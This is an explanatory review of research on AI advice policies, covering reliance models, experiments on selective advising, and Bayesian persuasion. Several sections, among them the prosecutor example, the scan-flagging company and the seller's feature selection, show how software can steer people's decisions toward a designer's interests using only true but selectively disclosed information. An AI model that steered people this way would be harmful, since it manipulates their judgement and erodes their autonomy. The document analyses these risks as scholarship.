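# When AI advice is chosen by its predicted effect on human decisions

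## How software decides when to give advice

In AI-assisted decision making, a computer model gives a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Physicians work this way when software reads a breast scan alongside them, as do American judges who look at a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant to await trial. Psychologists had long studied the same relationship between people, which they called a judge-advisor system. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) applies these terms to software. The judge receives the advice and is responsible for the final decision, and the advisor gives the advice.

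Most AI systems that advise people show their advice on every case. Noti and Chen (2022) noted this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* and asked when an algorithm should advise at all. An advice policy is the rule that determines whether, when and in what form a system shows its advice. The simplest policies always show it or never show it, while others consider the case, and sometimes the person, before choosing. In the setting studied by Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, the person makes every final decision, and the software can only show or withhold a recommendation. They distinguish this from settings in which software decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a person.

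The form of the advice can also be chosen. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) describes three common kinds of assistance in the research literature. Some systems give a recommendation immediately, often with a confidence score. Others give it only after the person has committed to a first answer. A third kind withholds the recommendation and gives only an explanation, which highlights the features that most influenced the model.

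### Reliance

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the advice. It is behaviour that an observer can record, whereas trust is an attitude. People can rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a client may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is their best option.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own choice. If the person and the AI gave the same answer to begin with, nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or kept their own view. Experimenters therefore usually ask for a first answer, show the advice, and then allow a revision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance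 and found this sequence in 20.

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two ratios that measure how well people avoid these errors. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong.

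These measures grade a person by how each case turned out, and whether this is fair is disputed. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) contrasts this outcome-graded reliance with strategy-graded reliance, which treats deferring to the AI as appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person would. Someone who accepts a rare mistake from a usually superior system has over-relied by the outcome-graded standard but acted appropriately by the strategy-graded one.

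### What a reliance model learns from

A reliance model is a statistical model that predicts how a person will respond to a given piece of advice. Wolczynski and colleagues' version estimates the probability that a particular person will accept a recommendation that contradicts their first judgement, given the features of the case. They propose fitting it to the person's past decisions, the confidence the person reported before receiving any advice, and whether the person accepted or rejected each contradicting recommendation. Confidence is worth collecting because earlier studies found that the surer people are of their first answer, the less likely they are to give it up, even when their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

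*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) trains a small neural network to predict a person's recorded decision from the task features, the AI's prediction and its explanation. Li and colleagues model decisions in two steps, using data from people who predicted diabetes with and without an AI's help. They first estimate how people weigh the features of a case when they decide alone, and then how much each form of assistance shifts those weights. A positive shift means that a person tends to trust the AI, and a negative shift means that they tend to go against it.

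The simplest model of how people respond to AI advice is a single curve showing the chance that a person classifies a case correctly for each probability *x* that the AI assigns to "true". Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) estimate this curve in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* from a record of how accurate people were at each value of *x*, without a theory of why people react as they do.

All of these approaches run into the same difficulty, which is that nobody can decide one case afresh both with the advice and without it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, get round this by giving each case to at least two people, one of whom sees the extra information. The difference between the two error rates, estimated for cases of each kind, is what they call the value of information:

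value of information = expected error without it − expected error with it

They prove that the best policy shows the information where this value is positive and, if only a limited number of cases can receive it, where the value is largest. The comparison holds only if who saw the information was random or as good as random. A policy based on a poor estimate can do worse than never showing the information, although they prove a limit on how much worse. The prediction is for an average member of the population, which matters a good deal.

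### Two people and one recommendation

Suppose someone has answered a yes/no question and the AI recommends the opposite answer, so exactly one of them is right. The AI is right with probability 0.6 and the person with probability 0.4, and nothing else about the case helps to tell which one is right.

The first person accepts right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. Showing them the recommendation corrects 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of such decisions, but it leads them to abandon a correct answer in 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Accuracy on these decisions falls by 0.06, so a policy that maximizes accuracy will withhold the recommendation even though it is more likely to be right than the person is.

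The second person accepts advice half the time, whether it is right or wrong. Advising them corrects 30% of their decisions and turns another 20% from right to wrong, a net gain of 10 percentage points. The same policy shows them the advice.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 30% | 50% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 60% | 50% |
| Decisions that advice repairs | 0.18 | 0.30 |
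| Decisions that advice spoils | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy without advice | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy with advice | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| What the policy does | withholds | shows |

Showing a person advice helps when *q* × *r* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *w*, where *q* is the probability that the advice is right, and *r* and *w* are the rates at which the person accepts right and wrong advice. This means *q* has to exceed two thirds for the first person and one half for the second.

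Both people do worse than the AI, whose accuracy on these cases is 0.60. By the strategy-graded standard, both should accept its advice every time. Their actual reliance levels are 0.42 and 0.50, so both under-rely. But the first person's entire loss from seeing the advice comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance in the ordinary sense. Guo and colleagues criticize the same confusion in published experiments. Teams in those experiments do worse than the AI alone, which would suggest that people follow it too little, but most of the measured loss comes from following it when it is wrong.

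The first person behaves oddly, and such people may not exist. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a similar "irrational" user, who rejects advice where their own judgement is weak and accepts it where their judgement is strong. On a set of loan data, a method that advised on every case raised this user's error rate from 22% to 41%. The researchers' own method, TeamRules, gave no advice and left the rate at 22%. But the user was simulated, and the software was given exact information about when the user would accept advice. There is some evidence that advice also makes real people's decisions worse. Noti and Chen reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people estimated the risk that defendants would break their release terms. When a person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's figure made the final estimate worse 32% of the time. This does not show that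 the same people were slow to accept good advice.

It also matters which prediction the policy uses. Noti and Chen trained theirs on 6,250 risk predictions by 250 people, labelling each one by whether the algorithm had been more accurate than the person. Such a policy would show the recommendation to both people in the example, because 0.6 is higher than 0.4 for both and the policy ignores how readily each accepts advice. The value-of-information rule would probably show it to both as well. If the population had equal numbers of the two types, the average gain would be 0.02, with the second person doing better and the first doing worse. TeamRules fits its model to one individual and shows advice only if that individual has at least an even chance of accepting it. It would therefore withhold the recommendation from the first person, whose chance is 0.42, and show it to the second, whose chance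 is exactly 0.5. The software can treat the two people differently only if it has a model of each of them, or of something that distinguishes them.

A policy may also withhold advice now so that the user is more likely to heed it later. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a user who is always right on familiar cases and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones, with an AI whose advice is never wrong. Over-reliance is impossible under that assumption, but each piece of redundant advice makes the user less likely to heed the next. A policy that gave no advice on familiar cases led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for none. They did not test the model on people. Wolczynski and colleagues give a related reason for withholding advice, which is that people spend time and effort reconciling contradictions. TeamRules withholds more advice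 as that time and effort increase.

Giving advice can still be better than withholding it. Agarwal and colleagues measured their curve in an online experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true, and the curve bent upwards towards confident assessments. With a curve of that shape, blurring the AI's estimate lowers accuracy. For example, telling people "0.7" when the estimate is sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 0.9 leads to less accurate decisions on average than telling them the actual estimate. Full disclosure was therefore the best policy for every case that a human decided. Participants paid too little attention to confident assessments, but the remedy was to let the software decide those cases alone, which the setting described above rules out. The curve is also an average over participants, so it may hide someone like the first person.

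### Informing and steering

Both people in the example faced the same question, and the software had the same recommendation for each, with the same chance of being right. It showed the recommendation to only one of them, solely because it predicted that they would react differently. The dispute is over whether a system may use such predictions to decide who receives true information.

Informing means choosing what to show based on its relevance to the question and letting the person weigh it. Steering means choosing what to show based on its predicted effect on the decision. Steering in this sense doesn't require saying anything false, and it can leave people better off, as it does the first person if accuracy is what counts. A rough test is to hold the evidence about the case fixed and change only the forecast of the person's reaction. If the display changes, the policy is steering.

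By that test, the accuracy-maximizing policy steers people, and so does the one that limits advice to keep a user's attention. Noti and Chen's policy comes closer to informing, since it depends on whether the person or the software is more likely to be right, but it also does some of the weighing for the person. A system that shows all its advice informs people, even if its designers know that some will use the advice badly. Li and colleagues call all AI assistance a "nudge", meaning anything that changes how a person weighs information. That is broader than steering, because advice influences people whether or not anyone planned the effect.

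Unlike "steering", the terms autonomy, manipulation and paternalism carry moral weight. Autonomy is a person's capacity to make decisions using their own judgement and for their own reasons. Manipulation is influence that is wrongful because it bypasses a person's judgement, though theories differ on what makes it wrongful. Paternalism is interfering with people's choices or information, without their consent, for their own good.

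The first person's autonomy is in dispute because they decided without knowing that a contrary recommendation existed. Responsibility for the result is also in dispute, because the first person signs a decision that is wrong in 60% of such cases, even though the software had the right answer each time and a policy designed by someone else withheld it. The policy's aim is disputed too. The example assumed that the aim was accuracy, but the same arithmetic works if "right" becomes "profitable for the seller" and the policy shows whatever the customer is likely to go along with. Schemmer and colleagues mention financial advisers who steer clients towards the products that earn the adviser the largest bonus. They observe that anyone who designs software for that purpose does not want customers to be able to tell good advice from bad.

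## Experiments in which software chose when to advise

The example of the two people assumed exact acceptance rates, but a working advice policy has to estimate them from records of past decisions. These estimates can be poor, or can go out of date once the policy changes what people see. Researchers have tested selective advice on live participants, on simulated experts and in mathematical models. The results of one large experiment favoured showing people everything.

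### Advice that waits for a first answer

Noti and Chen asked participants to read a description of a defendant and estimate, in steps of 10%, the chance that the defendant would commit another crime or miss a court date if a judge released them. The software then either showed participants a risk algorithm's estimate and let them revise their own, or showed nothing and kept their first estimate. Noti and Chen call this a two-sided interaction because the person's first estimate affects whether advice appears, and the advice affects the final estimate.

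Noti and Chen's policy uses a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether the algorithm or the person is likely to be closer to the truth. Its inputs are the case description (without race or gender), the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate. It contains no reliance model. Noti and Chen kept the risk algorithm separate from the advice policy so that the risk estimates would be trained only to be accurate and not to push people in some direction.

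Each of 1,096 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged 50 defendants. Courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew who later broke their release terms. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five conditions: the learned policy, advice on every case, advice at random times, no advice, or an "omniscient" policy that used the real outcomes to show advice exactly when the algorithm was closer than the worker.

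| | Learned policy | Constant advice | Random timing | No advice | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score: 1 − squared error | 0.781 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.719 | 0.825 |
| Score: 1 − error | 0.622 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.560 | 0.653 |
| Differing advice that participants adopted exactly | 73.5% | 30.5% | 68.3% | – | 72.3% |
| First estimate at least as close as the algorithm's | 62.5% | 58.0% | 56.8% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
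| Harmless defendants rated high-risk | 22.9% | 38.0% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 19.6% |
| Violators rated low-risk | 51.4% | 41.8% | 43.6% | 36.3% | 37.5% |

The learned policy beat constant advice on both scores, though only by a small margin on the squared-error score, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on that measure and 0.60 on the other, so people with selective advice did slightly worse than the algorithm on one and slightly better on the other. The policy showed advice on 37% of predictions. Advice at random times did no better than constant advice, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases, not just from advising less.

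Participants responded much more strongly to advice when they saw it less often. Part of the gap between 73.5% and 30.5% could arise because the learned policy picked cases where the person needed help. But the same pattern appeared within the random-timing group, where chance determined how much advice each person received, with a correlation of −0.23 between frequency and acceptance. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to frequent advice, though their experiment can't confirm the cause. Stronger responses didn't guarantee better decisions, since the random-timing group followed its advice readily and still did worse than the constant-advice group on squared error.

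People also learned from the advice. Their first estimates matched or beat the algorithm's more often under the learned policy than in any other group, and they improved over the 50 cases only under the learned and omniscient policies. This improvement was relative to the algorithm, and Noti and Chen found only a weak improvement relative to what the defendants actually did. As participants improved, the learned policy showed them less advice. Constant advice also taught people to copy the algorithm, which never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice chose zero in 10.5% of predictions and were unusually accurate when they did, but people with constant advice almost stopped choosing it. People under the learned policy chose it in 11.0% of predictions.

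In the last two rows of the table, which count an estimate above 30% as "high-risk", the learned policy produced far fewer false alarms than constant advice but missed more of the people who went on to break their terms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to detain a harmless person compared with releasing someone who reoffends. The policy's training data recorded only which estimate was closer to the outcome, so its training did not account for this tradeoff. The participants were lay people, and judges may respond differently.

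### The value of information and a budget

Giacchetta and colleagues based their policy, Learning to Selectively Disclose, on the value-of-information rule, which compares an average person's expected error with and without the information. The objective is to minimize the overall error rate while showing the information in no more than a fixed share of cases, called the budget. A budget makes sense when obtaining the information takes money or time, as with a biopsy.

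The best policy is a threshold rule. Suppose five emails have values of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, −0.02 and −0.10. If the budget allows two disclosures, the software shows the information for the first two emails. If the budget allows four, the software shows the information for only the first three, because the other two have negative values. The threshold is therefore the larger of zero and the cut-off that the budget implies.

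The two error rates that the rule compares have to be estimated from data. For each possible answer, Giacchetta and colleagues estimate how likely it is to be correct and how often people miss it with and without help, then add up the results. They estimate these separately for each answer because people confuse some categories more than others, and help affects some of these confusions more than others.

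They first tried the policy on recorded decisions. One set contained 1,000 emails that people had classified as genuine or fraudulent, with and without a model's prediction. People were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% with the prediction. More true information can never hurt an ideal reasoner on average (the next section explains why), so the loss must come from how people used the predictions. The policy reached about 81% with a budget of 30%. A simpler policy, which showed the prediction wherever a classifier was uncertain about the email, never did better than showing nothing, because a classifier's uncertainty shows how hard a case is but not whether help will improve the decision. The other set contained noisy photographs, which people classified with and without a short list of likely categories. They were right 85% of the time with the list and 77% without it, and the policy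 did best, at 86%, when it showed the list on nearly every photograph.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live studies with 545 participants, who each classified 20 emails or 20 photographs. In one condition the software decided when to show the help, and in the other the participants decided when to ask for it. Help was available on at most 6 or at most 14 of the 20 items. With photographs, participants were right 80% of the time when the software chose and 77% when they chose, a statistically significant difference. With emails the figures were 82% and 83%, and the difference was not significant. Neither study had a group that always saw the help or never saw it, so the live results don't show whether the policy beats those simpler alternatives.

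The email study may have found no benefit because people were less willing to follow advice they hadn't requested. They agreed with the model's prediction 85% of the time when it appeared unasked and 96% of the time when they had asked for it. If the software's prediction had replaced their answer whenever it appeared, accuracy would have risen from 82% to 85%. With photographs, the agreement rates were similar, at 91% and 93%. Giacchetta and colleagues point to psychological evidence that people think better of outcomes they produced themselves. People who ask for help on an email may also already be unsure of it, and the studies can't separate these explanations.

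This finding is compatible with the scarcity effect, because Noti and Chen compared rare advice with constant advice, whereas Giacchetta and colleagues compared unrequested advice with requested advice. Together, the two findings raise a problem for any policy that relies on past behaviour. The method for estimating the value of information assumes that a person's answer depends only on what they see in that case. If people heed rare advice more than frequent advice, and requested advice more than unrequested advice, an estimate made under one advice policy may be wrong under another.

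### Putting a price on contradiction

Neither of these policies counts the effort of dealing with a disagreement. In medicine this effort can decide whether anyone uses a system at all. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, therefore include in their objective a charge, α, for each piece of advice that contradicts the person's first judgement:

expected loss = (chance of acceptance × expected cost of following the advice) + (chance of rejection × expected cost of the person's own answer) + α

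The software gives advice only if the expected loss from advising is lower than the expected loss from leaving the person's answer alone. A reliance model estimates the chance that the person will accept the advice, using their confidence in their first answer and the confidence figure given with the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues propose fitting this model during a trial period in which mistakes have no consequences.

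With two possible answers and an equal cost of 1 for either kind of error, the formula becomes simple. If the advice is right with probability *q* and the person accepts it with probability *a*, contradicting the person pays when

*a* × (2*q* − 1) > α

Suppose the advice is 80% likely to be right and α is 0.1, so ten contradictions count as much as one wrong decision. For someone who accepts such advice half the time, the left side is 0.3, so the software gives the advice. For someone who accepts it 10% of the time, the left side is 0.06, so the software withholds the advice even though it is 80% likely to be right.

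The formula uses a single acceptance rate for right and wrong advice, so it can mispredict the effect on someone who accepts them at different rates. The first person in the earlier example accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice and had an overall acceptance rate of 42%. With no penalty for contradiction, the formula predicts that advice with a 60% chance of being right would raise this person's accuracy by 0.084, but the advice would lower it by 0.06.

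The 2024 method, also called TeamRules, chooses what to say as well as when to say it. Its advice comes from if-then rules, and each rule has a confidence figure, the share of past matching cases in which its advice was right. Earlier experiments found that people are more likely to accept advice when the AI's stated confidence is high compared with their own. During training, the method therefore favours rules that are accurate enough to persuade the particular person it advises in the cases where persuading them is most valuable. Wolczynski and colleagues call such advice "inherently convincing", meaning that it persuades through the quality of the rule and not through how the software presents it.

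The evaluation of TeamRules used only simulated experts. The cases came from data on heart disease, loan applications and a fictional set of employee records, and the simulated experts accepted advice according to a formula from earlier work with real people. Software that was trained only for accuracy and gave advice on every case often left these experts worse off than they were alone, even when it was more accurate than they were. TeamRules either improved the results or did no harm.

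In one simulation, a doctor diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men and 60% of women, and was 97.5% confident in its diagnoses of both. Most of the patients were men, but 65% of the advice from TeamRules was about women. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about women as the advice from the software trained only for accuracy.

A second simulation weighted a missed case of heart disease three times as heavily as a false alarm. With no penalty for contradicting the doctor, advising "disease" to a doctor who sees none lowers the expected loss whenever the chance of disease is above one quarter, because three times that chance then exceeds the chance that the patient is healthy. TeamRules corrected 70.6% of the cases that the doctor had missed in younger patients, compared with 49.2% for the accuracy-trained software. It succeeded by the stated objective even though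 it led the doctor to make 17.6% more errors overall, nearly all of them false alarms. The accuracy-trained software led to 41.4% more errors.

This simulation also casts doubt on the idea that the advice persuades because it is good. When TeamRules contradicted the doctor, its advice came with an average confidence of 87% but was right only 35% of the time. A rule's confidence covers all the patients it applies to, including those on whom the doctor would agree with it. The rule is less accurate when it contradicts the doctor, because the doctor is usually right. The confidence figure was therefore accurate for the rule as a whole but misleading about the advice the doctor had to weigh. The accuracy-trained software had the same problem, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 34%, so selective advising alone doesn't explain it.

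*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies similar ideas to sequences of decisions, such as those in driving. Its model includes the person's adherence level, the probability that they take a particular piece of advice in a particular situation. At each step the software either advises or "defers", leaving the person to act as they normally would. It maximizes the total reward over the whole sequence, minus a fixed penalty for each piece of advice. Chen and colleagues prove that, wherever the best policy gives advice, the expected gain over giving no further advice is at least as large as the penalty. Raising the penalty therefore limits advice to where it matters most. The model treats the adherence level as fixed, which the scarcity effect gives reason to doubt.

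When a person makes a series of decisions, the best advice may not be the best action. Chen and colleagues credit this result to an earlier model by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, where it can occur when people often don't follow advice. Suppose a short route takes 20 minutes if the driver follows a later instruction and 60 minutes if they miss it, while a longer route always takes 30. A driver who follows the later instruction half the time will average 40 minutes on the short route, so the software should recommend the longer one. It should recommend the short route only to a driver who follows the instruction more than three quarters of the time. Here the forecast of the driver's behaviour changes what the software recommends, not only whether it gives advice.

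### An experiment that favoured showing everything

Agarwal and colleagues paid online participants to judge whether statements from a database built on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then among the leading models, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements with an estimate of 0.7 were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20.

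For *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each in July 2024, always with the AI's estimate in view. They used the resulting accuracy curve to predict the accuracy of five policies. In August they publicly registered their plan for a second round, so they could not choose the policies to suit its results. In September they tested all five policies on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

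When people decided every statement, they were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's full estimate and 68.9% with no estimate for the individual statement. A display with only three possible values did as well as the full estimate, at 72.5%. All five results fell within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions from the first round. The prediction for people given no such estimate was the furthest off, possibly because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people.

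Withholding the AI's estimate looked better once the software could decide some statements without a person. When the software decided the statements on which the AI was confident and left the rest to people, accuracy was 74.9% if people saw the estimate and 74.7% if they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hiding the estimate made almost no difference because people gained little from one close to 50%. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of 2026, the best combination of people and software would be negligibly more accurate than the software alone.

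One argument for withholding advice is that people stop thinking when they have it. When participants saw the estimate, they spent less time, searched less and reported using fewer outside sources, with reductions of 9% to 11%. These reductions in effort were too small to outweigh the benefit of the information, but they may be larger elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI advice reduced effort by nearly 40% and people were more accurate with a less precise AI.

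The result doesn't contradict Noti and Chen's, because the two policies used different information. In the fact-checking experiment, people saw the AI's estimate before they answered, so no policy could use their first answer. Full disclosure was the best of the policies that depend on the AI's estimate alone. Noti and Chen's policy used both the person's first answer and the algorithm's, so it could predict which was better. The effects of the advice also differed, as the predictions made people classifying emails less accurate on average, whereas the estimates made the fact-checkers more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimated separate curves for people with different comprehension scores, effort and early accuracy, and found that tailoring the policy to these differences would add little.

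### What each objective rewards

All of these policies count good decisions in some form, but they differ in what happens when a person rejects the advice.

| | What the policy maximizes | What a rejected recommendation costs |
|---|---|---|
| Noti and Chen | Showing the algorithm's estimate exactly when it is closer to the truth than the person's | Nothing |
| Giacchetta and colleagues | Correct decisions within a budget | One of the allowed disclosures |
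| Wolczynski and colleagues | Value of decisions minus the cost of contradictions | The full charge for a contradiction, with no benefit |
| Chen and colleagues | Total reward minus a penalty for each piece of advice | The full penalty, with little or no benefit |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Correct decisions | Nothing |

Noti and Chen's objective and the main one in the fact-checking experiment depend only on whether an answer is right. Giacchetta and colleagues' objective does too, although under their budget, advice nobody will use takes the place of advice that could have helped. The objectives that include a penalty for advising also give acceptance a value. They don't reward the software for an acceptance that makes a decision worse, but they discourage it from advising people who are unlikely to listen. As the penalty rises, the software contradicts only people who are likely to give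 way. The penalty may be reasonable because advice takes up an expert's time, but somebody has to set it, and that choice determines how often a stubborn expert hears a second opinion.

None of the policies in the table rewards acceptance for its own sake, unlike the code-suggestion tools in a later section, which learn from acceptance alone. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what their method would recommend if the designer wanted people to follow the AI, whether or not that made them more accurate. The best display then changed from the full estimate to a signal with two values, which shows which way the AI leans but not how sure it is.

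## A mathematical model of persuading with true information

Economists have asked whether someone who controls information can influence a person who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the control works. This question belongs to information design, the study of choosing what others will learn in order to influence what they do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) set out the field's basic model, in which a sender chooses what information to produce, and a receiver sees it and acts. The model, also called Bayesian persuasion, is named after Bayes's rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability.

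### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. The judge and the prosecutor both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants a just verdict and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows which investigation he chose.

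Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with something in between, an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones:

chance of a "guilty" report = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

chance of guilt after that report = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

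The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows half of them are innocent. She acquits the other 40%, who are certainly innocent.

No investigation can do better for the prosecutor. The judge's beliefs after the report must average to the belief she started with, and here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, so she can't convict more than 60% of defendants without the average rising above 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition is the only limit Bayes's rule places on the sender. The condition also explains why the prosecutor can't call everyone guilty. As Dughmi and Xu (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, a judge who knew of such a policy would ignore the report and acquit.

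The prosecutor gains because the judge would have acquitted without a report. A report that lowers her belief in the defendant's guilt from 30% to zero therefore doesn't change her decision, while one that raises it to 50% leads her to convict. In general, a sender can benefit from persuasion if the receiver isn't already doing what the sender wants and a small change in belief wouldn't change what the receiver does.

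### Software that flags patients for a scan

Suppose a company sells software that flags patients for a costly scan, and the company earns money from every scan. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 are ill. The doctor considers an unnecessary scan as bad as a missed illness, so she orders a scan if the chance of illness is at least 50%. The example also works if the software is imperfect, because "ill" can stand for the most accurate finding the software can make.

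The company's best rule is the same as the prosecutor's. The software flags all 300 ill patients and 300 of the 700 healthy ones, and the company tells the doctor the rule.

| Per 1,000 patients | Software shows nothing | Software shows all it knows | Software follows the company's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| Ill patients missed | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy patients scanned | 0 | 0 | 300 |
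| Doctor's mistakes | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The doctor correctly believes that a flagged patient has an even chance of being ill and that an unflagged patient is healthy. The flags still lead her to order twice as many scans as she would with full information. By her own standard she does no better than she would without the software, since she makes 300 mistakes either way.

For a doctor who scans only at a 75% chance of illness, the best rule flags 400 patients, 100 of them healthy. This is steering by the test given earlier, because some healthy patients would get a flag under one doctor and not under the other. The share of patients scanned is the share who are ill divided by the doctor's threshold, so the effect is larger when doctors act on small risks. If 3% of patients are ill and the doctor scans at a 10% risk, the company can get 30% of patients scanned. The next section considers whether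 this influence is wrongful.

### Why free information can't harm an ideal reasoner

The doctor would have done best if the software had shown everything it knew. This is an example of a general result usually credited to the statistician David Blackwell. Someone who follows Bayes's rule and can take in information without effort never makes worse decisions, on average, by having more of it.

Information lets a person choose differently in cases they would otherwise have to treat alike. Suppose a doctor wants to scan only patients who are ill, and each patient has a 30% chance of being ill. If she scans nobody, she is right 70% of the time. A test then raises the chance to 60% for four patients in ten and lowers it to 10% for the other six. She scans only the first group and is right in 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 78% of cases. A weaker test that moved the chance only to 40% or 20% would never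 change her decision, so she would still be right 70% of the time. She can always ignore a result, so a test cannot make her decisions worse on average, though it can mislead her about a particular patient.

Blackwell's result covers one person deciding alone. When people's choices affect each other, full information can leave everyone worse off. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of Google reducing congestion by giving drivers imprecise information about traffic.

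A designer with the same aims as an ideal reasoner therefore gains nothing by withholding free information. Withholding it from a single decision-maker can be justified only by the person's errors, the attention it takes up, or a difference between the person's aims and someone else's. These reasons justify quite different policies.

### What silence reveals

An ideal reasoner also learns from what a sender leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied senders who must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth. They showed why such a sender may be unable to hide anything.

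Suppose the scan company's software gives each patient an accurate risk score of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, all equally common. The company can show the score or hide it, and it wants the doctor to think the risk is high. If it hid every score, the doctor would assume the average, 50%, so the company would do better to show scores of 60% and 80%. But once it shows those, a hidden score must be 20% or 40%. The doctor then assumes 30%, so the company does better to show scores of 40% as well. Only scores of 20% remain hidden, so the doctor knows that any hidden score is 20%.

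The argument works only if the doctor knows that a score exists and which way the company wants to push her. Suppose the software has no score for half the patients, whose average risk is also 50%, and the doctor can't tell a missing score from a hidden one. The company can now hide the 20s and the 40s. The patients without a visible score then have an average risk of about 43%, so showing a 40 would lower the doctor's estimate. Even an ideal reasoner then overestimates the risk for some patients and underestimates it for others, though her estimates are right on average.

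Silence is also informative when a policy is meant to help people. Participants who knew the rule Noti and Chen's software used to determine when to give advice could have taken its silence as mild support for their first answer. A later section covers how people actually interpret silence.

### People who take what they see at face value

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models software that sees every feature of a case and shows a few of them to a person with limited time. The software is designed to produce the outcome the person wants. The paper compares "sophisticated" people, who know the software's rule for choosing features and draw conclusions from its choice, with "naive" people, who use the features they are shown but ignore why the software chose them.

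In one of Guo and Spiess's examples, a house may need a small repair costing 1 and a large repair costing 9, each with a 50% chance, and the software can report on only one of them. It reports on the small repair if the house needs exactly one repair, and on the large repair if it needs both or neither. A sophisticated buyer who reads that the house doesn't need the small repair can work out that it needs the large one, while a naive buyer thinks the chance of the large repair is still 50%. The sophisticated buyer always knows the full cost, but the naive buyer's estimate of it has an average squared error of 10.25. If the software always reported on the large repair, that error would be only 0.25. Because a policy that works well for people who understand it can be very bad for those who don't, Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive person.

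Sometimes the naive person is better off if the software shows nothing. Suppose patients are equally likely to have disease A, disease B or neither, and never have both. If a patient has neither and the software reports only that A is absent, a naive doctor raises her estimate for B from one third to one half, and her squared error summed over the two diseases rises from 0.22 to 0.25. The best policy for her is for the software to name the disease when the patient has one and otherwise show nothing. A doctor who knew this policy would infer from seeing nothing that the patient has neither disease, and would make no error.

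Guo and Spiess also simulated naive buyers judging 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. The buyers estimated each home's value and its other features from whatever the software showed. The researchers scaled the error so that it equaled 1 when the software showed nothing.

| What the simulated buyer saw | Error |
|---|---|
| The same 10 features for every home | 0.385 |
| 10 features chosen for each home | 0.160 |
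| All 43 features | 0.236 |
| As many chosen features as helped (typically 25) | 0.132 |

The result supports withholding information less strongly than it seems to, because the software in effect had the answer. It chose features by how much each one reduced the buyer's error on that particular home, and the error included the distance from the home's recorded value. It could therefore pick true facts that would lead the buyer towards that value. Software helping someone to value an unsold house would have only its own estimate to aim at. A seller's software could use the same method to pick true facts that made the buyer's guess too high. Guo and Spiess assume shared aims and leave conflicting ones for later work, but they note that a designer with other aims could deceive people by leaving out the most relevant features, even if every feature shown was accurate.

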